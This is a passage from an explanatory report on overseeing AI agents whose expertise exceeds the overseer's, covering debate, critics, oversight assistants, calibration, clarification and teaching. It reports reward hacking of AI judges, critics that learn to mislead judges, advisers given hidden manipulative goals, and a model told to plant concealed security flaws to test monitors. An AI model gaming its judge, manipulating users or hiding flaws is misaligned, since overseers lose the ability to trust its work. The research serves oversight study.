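This result is firmer than Carro's in one respect, because these people started above 50%. But both studies compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time, and nobody would use such an adviser. Rahman and colleagues report separate results for when the adviser was right and when it was wrong, so we can estimate how people would do with a better one. People ended up with the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

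The table applies these rates to an agent that is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, assuming people would respond to the agent as they did to the consultant.

| In 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Hear only the agent's case | 37 | 144 | 793 |
| Hear a debate | 70 | 269 | 701 |

Debate nearly doubles both the errors caught and the false alarms, so the share of rejections that are justified stays at about one in five. The estimate probably overstates how many errors people catch when only the agent argues its case, because people who knew that an agent was usually right would trust it more and catch fewer than 37. Even so, it helps explain why two earlier experiments, by Recchia and by Jain and their colleagues, found no overall benefit from showing people the case for both sides.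 When an agent is usually right, having an equally skilled advocate argue for the wrong answer reduces accuracy considerably. The harm is smaller if a rejection only triggers a second look by a specialist.

Debate did make people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy with a single adviser, which is worse than the baseline.

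### When one criticism is enough

Elasky and colleagues tested a procedure in which a strong model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. This avoids forcing any AI to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The researchers compared the procedure with letting the proposer argue for its own solution unopposed.

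The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a June 2026 update of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and also reports that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

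A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, an overseer could read one good criticism and spend the rest of her time checking it. An overseer who can't check the criticism would be like the weak judges that got no benefit.

### Debate as a training signal

People can't judge as many debates as training requires, so developers would use an AI judge. As with human raters, the model learns to exploit a single AI judge's errors as training continues, which is known as reward hacking. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave early evidence that training models to win debates could make judges more accurate. More recently, researchers have studied whether this training also improves the models' answers.

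In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary setup, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour, so six votes gave it 0.75. In the debate setup, a copy of the model criticized the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, 0.25 in this example. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

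Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and then held steady.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so doesn't know when to stop training.

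The critic could also learn to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, it soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think debate training is likely to lead to exploitation unless developers restrict the players somehow. However, a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues also cite another team's work, in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic increasingly misled the judge.

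The instructions to the critic made little difference. In some runs the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. A critic trained this way may not give a hospital manager a fair opinion. Developers might use debate to train a better solver and then discard the critic.

All of this work used problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that a weak judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions without definite answers. Those would include whether two groups of patients were similar enough to compare.

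### Assistants that investigate for the overseer

An oversight assistant looks for things to question, whereas a debater argues about an answer that somebody has already questioned. For example, the assistant might search the traces of 500 hospital evaluations for every case where the agent left out an outcome that was in the data, and show the manager where each omission occurred.

Such an assistant doesn't have to be more capable than the agent overall. Developers can train it for one kind of search, particularly where a problem is hard to find but easy to confirm. Finding a request that makes an agent delete files without permission might take thousands of attempts, but ordinary software can confirm that the files are gone, so developers can reward the assistant for each confirmed discovery without asking a person to judge it. This doesn't work as well for a misleading choice of outcome,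 because an expert has to decide whether the choice was misleading.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple assistant with no special training. In the experiment, 120 people consulted an AI adviser on decisions such as which fund to invest in or which candidate to hire. Some advisers were honest, while others had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. For half the participants, the assistant, a second and weaker AI, read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation.

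The manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warnings and 30.4% with them. The warnings had the smallest effect in the hiring task, where it was not statistically significant. They also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the assistant often wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user.

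Whether such an assistant does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. If one adviser in 100 is manipulative, the warnings would prevent about 35 bad decisions and disrupt about 850 good ones over 10,000 conversations. The two numbers would be equal only if about one adviser in five was manipulative. These figures overstate the harm, because some people who were swayed by a warning still made a reasonable decision. For example, when an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder, people who had received a warning often offered it the specific files instead.

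### Who checks the assistant?

Participants in that study rated the assistant's trustworthiness 3.9 out of 5 on average, even though manipulative advisers still succeeded in nearly a third of conversations. An overseer who takes an assistant's silence to mean that advice is sound could easily become overconfident.

She can guard against false alarms by asking for evidence. If the assistant says the agent ignored the death register, it should point to the register and to the place in the log where the agent chose its data. Then she only has to trust what she can see. Asking for evidence doesn't help with problems the assistant missed, because an empty report looks the same whether the assistant was thorough or careless.

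Adding a third AI to check the second raises the same question, and each additional check can fail, as the calculations by Engels and colleagues showed. The extra AI is especially weak protection if it is another copy of the same model. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a false belief, then had panels of three discuss their verdicts. In panels of identical models, a lone judge with a true belief abandoned the correct answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with a false belief switched to it only 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, the correct minority switched 11% of the time and the mistaken minority 28%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the difference may not be due entirely to the mix of models.

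If developers use a fixed assistant's findings in training, the agent could learn to satisfy that assistant without being right, as the solver in Google DeepMind's experiment did with a fixed judge. A developer could keep one assistant out of training and use it only for audits.

An organisation can also measure what an assistant misses by giving it work with known faults. The hospital could take 20 old evaluations that specialists have already corrected, restore the original mistakes, and mix them with sound ones. If the assistant found 15 of the 20 and raised two false alarms, the manager would have some idea of how much to trust it when it reports no problems. She would still not know how well it finds mistakes that no specialist has ever noticed.

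## How can an agent show its overseer where it may be wrong?

An agent could mark the parts of its work that are most likely to be wrong, so that its overseer can spend her time, or a specialist's, on those parts instead of searching through everything. This works only if the agent's mistakes tend to be in the parts it marks and the overseer interprets the marks correctly.

### What calibration measures

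Suppose an agent answers 200 questions and states its confidence in each answer, and an expert then marks them.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

The agent is well calibrated when it states 55% and clearly overconfident when it states 95%. Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here the error is 9 points, because half the answers have a gap of 15 points, 30% have a gap of 5, and the rest have none.

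The overseer also needs the agent's right answers to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones, because a low calibration error alone doesn't help her decide which answers to check. This agent was right 72% of the time overall, so it could have had no calibration error by stating 72% for every answer. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The agent in the table scores 0.62, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

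### Where the figure comes from

Language models write in small units called tokens and compute a probability for every token that could come next. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to 100%. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

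Token probabilities are less informative in reasoning models, because these models have usually reached an answer in their chain of thought before they write it out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens in one such model and found a calibration error of 36 points. The averages were much too high to take literally, but their AUC was 0.72, so they could still have helped an overseer decide which answers to review first.

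Another method is to measure agreement among repeated runs, as Jain and colleagues did. Anyone with access to the model can do this, but it multiplies the computation required, and somebody has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. A mistake that the model makes every time will also look like certainty.

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Earlier studies disagree about how well this works. Steyvers and colleagues cite a study that found stated confidence less accurate than token probabilities, while Damani and colleagues cite one that found it better calibrated in models trained on human feedback. Models are generally overconfident, and some become more so when they reason for longer.

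### Fifty steps at 98%

If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For a 90% chance of no errors, each step would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

Real errors are rarely independent. One misread instruction can spoil twenty steps, which concentrates the errors in fewer runs and makes flawless runs more common than the calculation suggests. Agents also repair some of their mistakes, and other mistakes don't affect the result. The 36% therefore shows how quickly small risks add up, but it isn't a sound estimate for a particular agent.

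Even with an accurate overall figure, she wouldn't know which steps to check. Suppose that 45 of the steps are 99.9% reliable and the other five are 82% reliable. The chance of a flawless run is about 35%, almost the same as before. But if the agent identifies the five weak steps and she has them checked and corrected, the chance rises to about 96%. If all fifty steps were equally reliable, checking any five would barely help.

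A single confidence figure also combines doubts that call for different responses. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to clean up the customer database. The agent might be unsure whether two records belong to the same person, which it can often settle by looking at more data. It might be unsure whether "clean up" includes removing customers who haven't bought anything for five years. More data won't settle that, because it depends on what the owner wants. It might also be unsure whether deleting a record would delete the invoices linked to it, which it could test on a copy of the database. If the agent reports only that it is 90% confident, the owner can't tell whether to answer a question, wait for a test or make a backup.

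### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models on questions with known answers and give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets no more than a mistake, so the training favours confident guessing.

Damani and colleagues instead had the model state its confidence with each answer, and subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, then

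reward = c − (q − c)²

The penalty is the Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used to measure people's confidence after debates. The table shows the rewards when the answer really has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

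If an agent states a chance q of being right and the true chance is p, its average reward is 2pq − q², which equals p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the agent does best by stating the true chance. Its average reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also encourages the agent to give the best available answer.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get the best possible score, 0, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A truthful confidence of 0.7 would average −0.21. The type of penalty also matters. The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade confidence, sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If developers combined it with the same reward for correctness, a truthful confidence of 0.5 would average about −0.19,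 and a deliberate mistake at zero confidence would again score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tried it on more questions of this kind and on six other tests, including trivia, science and mathematics.

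| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward removed nearly all the calibration error on familiar questions and barely reduced accuracy. On the other tests, the error was 21 points, which is less than half of what the ordinary reward produced but still large enough to mislead an overseer badly. The AUC was a little under 0.7 on both sets of tests, so the model often assigned more confidence to a wrong answer than to a right one.

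Telling the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 9 points even without that extra thinking. An organisation should therefore expect much less from instructing an agent to admit its doubts than from choosing one trained to do so.

The researchers also tested whether the model's statements were consistent. When a question has only one right answer, the model's confidence in the different answers it gives over several attempts should add up to no more than 100%. On unfamiliar tests, the total was often higher. An overseer can use this check without knowing the subject. If an agent is 80% sure of one diagnosis and, on a second attempt, 70% sure of an incompatible one, at least one figure must be too high.

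The training needs an answer key, which people lack for work beyond their expertise. Developers can train on questions with known answers and hope that the calibration carries over, but the results on the other tests show that it may carry over only partly. If developers used human approval in place of the answer key, the same formula would instead reward the agent for predicting how likely the overseer was to approve, and its confidence would be highest where it was most persuasive.

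### How people read an agent's doubts

Most people never see a model's token probabilities and have to judge its confidence from its text. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

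A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The opening phrase also strongly affected their confidence. When the researchers selected only the cases where the phrase matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates were noticeably more accurate.

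However, this did not help people answer the questions themselves. Few of them knew the subjects, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. When an agent honestly says it is not sure, an overseer without expertise can mainly use that as a reason to consult someone else.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases on people who could look things up. The study gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but".

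| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly improved people's performance overall, and people did no worse when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, even the people who saw first-person hedges did much worse than those with no AI.

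Kim and colleagues had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. People who saw the first-person version also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6%, against 33.0% for people who saw no hedges at all), perhaps because the hedges made them more careful in general. Hedges that matched the AI's real doubts might help more. They might also lead people to trust every answer without one, a risk this experiment couldn't measure. One participant already reasoned this way: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

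Companies may hesitate to use first-person hedges, even though they are more effective than impersonal ones, because people's willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it used them. Willingness did not fall with impersonal hedges.

Ordinary phrases are also an imprecise way to express a probability. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though few people would distinguish sharply between the two. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.

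Stating confidence as a number avoids that ambiguity but can still mislead. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions alone and again after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0% and their confidence from 66.7% to 77.7%. Another group also saw the model's stated confidence. Their accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their confidence rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%. The model was overconfident, and seeing its stated confidence made people more overconfident too.

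### When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent can also act on its doubts by pausing to ask a question. Suppose a question takes the overseer five minutes to answer and a mistake would take her two hours to fix. If her answer would prevent the mistake, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 4% (5 minutes divided by 120). If her answer would prevent only half of such mistakes, the threshold doubles to about 8%. If the mistake would take 100 hours to fix and her answer would prevent it, the agent should ask even when the chance is one in a thousand. An agent that states 98% confidence when it should state 85% will skip many questions it ought to ask.

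Anthropic published data in 2026 on how often Claude Code, its programming agent, asks for clarification. The data cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to MarketNews. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, the software company Cosmic reports. These pauses matter more as people approve fewer actions individually. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers.

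Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the agent's most common reasons for pausing: to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify vague requests (13%). Most of these pauses concern what the user wants. The figures measure how often the agent asked, but not whether it asked when it would otherwise have gone wrong, or whether the user's answer helped.

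An overseer who lacks expertise can find it hard to choose between approaches. If an agent asks her which of two statistical models to use, she may pick one at random or tell the agent to decide, and either way the choice will be recorded as approved by a human. She is more likely to choose well if the agent explains what depends on the choice, for example by asking whether the hospital's manager wants to count deaths at home as failures of the discharge rule.

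Two agents with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In each audit, the agent gives a verdict and states its confidence, and a policy then decides whether a clinician must review the verdict. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. This is probably because the policy could single out Sonnet 5's errors more easily, an advantage that a comparison of accuracy would not reveal.

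### Caution with a statistical guarantee

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts an agent's caution according to how often it does harm. At each step the agent has several possible actions and scores the usefulness of each. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of weaker overseers, which can be small AI models, also score every option. The method adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback, and treats the total as a measure of concern. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

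usefulness − λ × concern

where λ is the current level of caution. Suppose an action has a usefulness of 1.0 and a concern of 0.8, while the fallback has a usefulness of 0.3 and no concern. When λ is 0.5, the action wins by 0.6 to 0.3. When λ is 1, it loses by 0.2 to 0.3, and the agent takes the fallback.

The user sets a target for the share of actions that do harm, such as 5%. With the step size from one of the experiments, each harmful action then raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful one, and caution keeps rising as long as more than one action in twenty does harm.

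Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can exceed the target only by a margin that shrinks as the number of actions grows. If λ has to rise from 0 to 3 before the agent always chooses the fallback, the margin is at most 11 divided by the number of actions, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.4 after 3,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

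The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The fallback was the solution that took the least work. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the solutions, and each copy had only four randomly chosen project files for context.

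| Method | Solutions used that had a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at a target of 5% the agent solved only half as many problems as it did without oversight. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss, because the 29.0% solved without oversight includes solutions that passed the tests but contained a planted flaw. In a separate trial on text-based games, the method held ethical violations to 10.9% with a target of 10% and to 6.2% with a target of 5%. At the 5% target, 100 moves were probably too few for the rate to settle.

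The guarantee depends on conditions that many real tasks don't meet:

- The fallback must never do harm. For an agent that orders medicines, doing nothing could be dangerous.
- The system must find out whether each action did harm. The proof allows for random noise and limited delays in this information.
- The weaker overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, or raising λ won't rule it out.
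- The user must care about the long-run average. The guarantee says nothing about any single action, and Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

The second condition is the hardest to meet when there is an expertise gap. The researchers knew which solutions had flaws because they had planted them. If a real overseer recognises only half of the harmful actions, the method will hold the rate of harmful actions she recognises to 5%, but the true rate could settle at 10%. If she recognises none, λ will fall after every action, and the agent will become less cautious as it does more harm.

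### Confident, wrong and beyond the overseer's knowledge

All of these signals can fail together. If an agent has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer every time, assign it a high probability and not ask the overseer about it. If the subject is beyond her expertise, she won't notice the error either.

Better calibration makes this less common but can't eliminate it. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 50 of them will be wrong, and its confidence won't help her find them. Omissions are even harder to find, because an agent attaches confidence only to the statements it makes. It could have given a justified 99% to every figure in the hospital's report without revealing that deaths were missing.

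An overseer can still estimate how common such errors are by having a specialist check a random sample of the confident answers. If the specialist checks 60 and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%, because a 5% rate would produce an error-free sample of that size less than one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires an error-free sample of about 300. Sampling helps the overseer judge whether to trust the agent's confidence in general, but it doesn't find the errors outside the sample, and it requires a specialist who can recognise errors.

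If no such specialist exists, she can ask the agent to predict something she can observe later. An agent that redesigns a warehouse's ordering system could forecast how many products will run out next month and state its confidence. She can check these forecasts without expertise by counting the empty shelves, and after a few dozen she would have a calibration table for the agent in its own domain. However, the forecasts might come true even if the agent's reasoning was wrong, and she may learn that a forecast failed only after the damage is done. So before an action she can't reverse, she needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, however good its record.

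## Can an agent teach its overseer enough to judge its work?

The overseer could judge the agent's work herself if she learned enough about the subject. The agent is an obvious teacher, since it knows the subject and is already working on her problem.

Teaching an overseer a concept can help her judge more work than explaining a single answer does. If the hospital's agent tells the manager that readmissions fell partly because more patients died at home, she understands that one report better. If it teaches her to ask which patients could no longer be readmitted, she can use the question on reports that nobody has explained to her. When the next report says that the waiting list for hip operations shrank by 300, she can ask how many of those patients had the operation and how many died, moved away or paid for private treatment. Falls on a ward may likewise drop because the staff have started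 keeping frail patients in bed. She would know what to ask about an evaluation, though she still couldn't run one herself.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

An ambitious attempt at this kind of teaching used chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, so it may have learned things that no person knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

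AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The network turns each position into thousands of numbers, and the researchers looked for concepts as patterns in those numbers. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ is the list of numbers at one step of the chosen line and z⁻ the list at the same step of a rejected line, they looked for a list of weights v such that

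v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Among the lists that fit, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This sets many of the weights to zero and so strips out irrelevant information. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Nobody had to define the concept in advance. To improve their chances of finding new concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also focused on two layers of the network in which AlphaZero's games produced more independent patterns than grandmasters' games did (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer, 6,771 versus 6,544 in the other).

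The researchers discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts as useless for teaching. To test each one, they collected positions that exemplified it and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with its teacher on the best move less than 20% of the time. They then tested this student on positions it had not seen. In the examples they report, students learned faster from concept positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the gains did not come only from copying a stronger player.

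The next filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Each grandmaster then solved a set of puzzles alone, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

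| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to that same square. The weakness later makes a queen sacrifice work. After studying this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

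The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation across concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors, which is still more than chance would easily produce.

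The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles the second time. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. The AI students had a comparison group trained on random positions, and a second group of grandmasters taught with random positions would have made the result much more convincing.

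The study also didn't test oversight. The grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's moves, but nobody asked them to spot a bad one. The study didn't produce a reliable description of what they had learned either, since the researchers say their own explanations may not fully capture the concepts. That matters because an overseer who rejects an agent's work usually has to give a reason.

Teaching a few experts doesn't guarantee that others will learn. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that people must be able to recognise a machine's strategy as better, learn it and pass it on. It gives AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, as its example of a system whose discoveries have not yet become human intuitions.

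### A teacher that keeps track of its pupil

World champions can learn from examples alone because they already know so much about chess, but the hospital manager would need a teacher that explained things in words and noticed what confused her. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach this way. The model would hold a conversation, work out what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer help without waiting for the right question. The user would in turn come to understand the model better.

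The proposal is based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. A chess tutor might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and design puzzles to address that weakness. It might also coin a word for a concept that has no human name, so that the two could discuss it. The hospital's agent might notice that the manager compares counts correctly but assumes that everyone sent home could come back, and begin by addressing that assumption.

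Kim and colleagues did not test the idea, and it depends on a skill that models may lack. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard exam questions were for people, and compared the estimates with real students' results. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks the questions by difficulty in the same order as the students' results do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

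The average across all models and subjects was 0.28. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the average was only 0.13. Advanced models generally overestimated the students. They also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so asking a second model may not expose the mistake.

Telling a model to imagine a weak student didn't reliably help. When the models took the exams in that role, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, according to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*. They kept answering correctly where a weak student would make mistakes. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates over several imagined students worked somewhat better, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47.

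I don't think this rules out the proposal. The models had to predict how a whole population would do without seeing anyone's answers, whereas a tutor can ask a question and see what the pupil gets wrong. Newer models may also predict better. But an agent that relies on its first guess will probably skip the step the manager needs, because that step looks too easy to mention.

AI tutoring can work well in schools when humans supervise it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which students answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.8% of the time after help from a supervised AI tutor and 61.7% after help from a human tutor. The estimated probability that the AI tutor did better was 93.6%. An overseer learning from an agent that knows more than anyone around her would have no supervisor to correct what it teaches.

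### Learning from an agent and learning about it

An overseer can learn the subject from an agent or learn how far to trust the agent. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) separated these two kinds of learning in an experiment where 288 people predicted house prices with help from machine learning models.

Suppose a house valuer's estimates typically miss by £30,000 and the AI's by £10,000, and that their errors are independent and not biased high or low. The average of the two estimates typically misses by about £15,800. If she learns enough from the AI to cut her own typical error to £20,000, the average misses by about £11,200. If she learns nothing about houses but learns to give the AI's estimate nine tenths of the weight, the combined estimate misses by about £9,500.

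People learned more about house prices from models that showed their rules, especially simple models that used few factors. When the rules were hidden or more complicated, people learned less about prices but relied more on the models' advice, which they otherwise gave too little weight. People who were weak at the task did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, while people who were good at it did best with a model that hid its rules.

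I think learning the subject matters more for oversight than these results suggest. If the AI begins to overvalue houses on a flood plain by £100,000, the valuer who gives its estimate nine tenths of the weight will set her own valuation about £90,000 too high. She has learned how reliable the AI is on average, which doesn't help her recognise the cases where it fails.

An overseer could instead study where the agent tends to go wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes lessons in a language model's failure patterns, tested on MMLU, the exam questions from the sandwiching trial. The lessons had named all but one of the subjects where people improved. People seem to have learned a list of weak spots, which helps only with failures that are on the list.

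Overseers may learn even less from experience alone. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each completed six tasks with an agent, four with planted defects. People who said they used such agents often were no better at resolving the defects than people who didn't. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result doesn't support the hope that overseers will pick up the skill on their own.

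### How to tell whether the teaching worked

People who check facts well with an AI's help may have learned nothing from it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a stricter test of learning. After a delay, people who have used the AI should judge new claims without it, and researchers should compare their results with those of people who practised without AI and people who did something unrelated.

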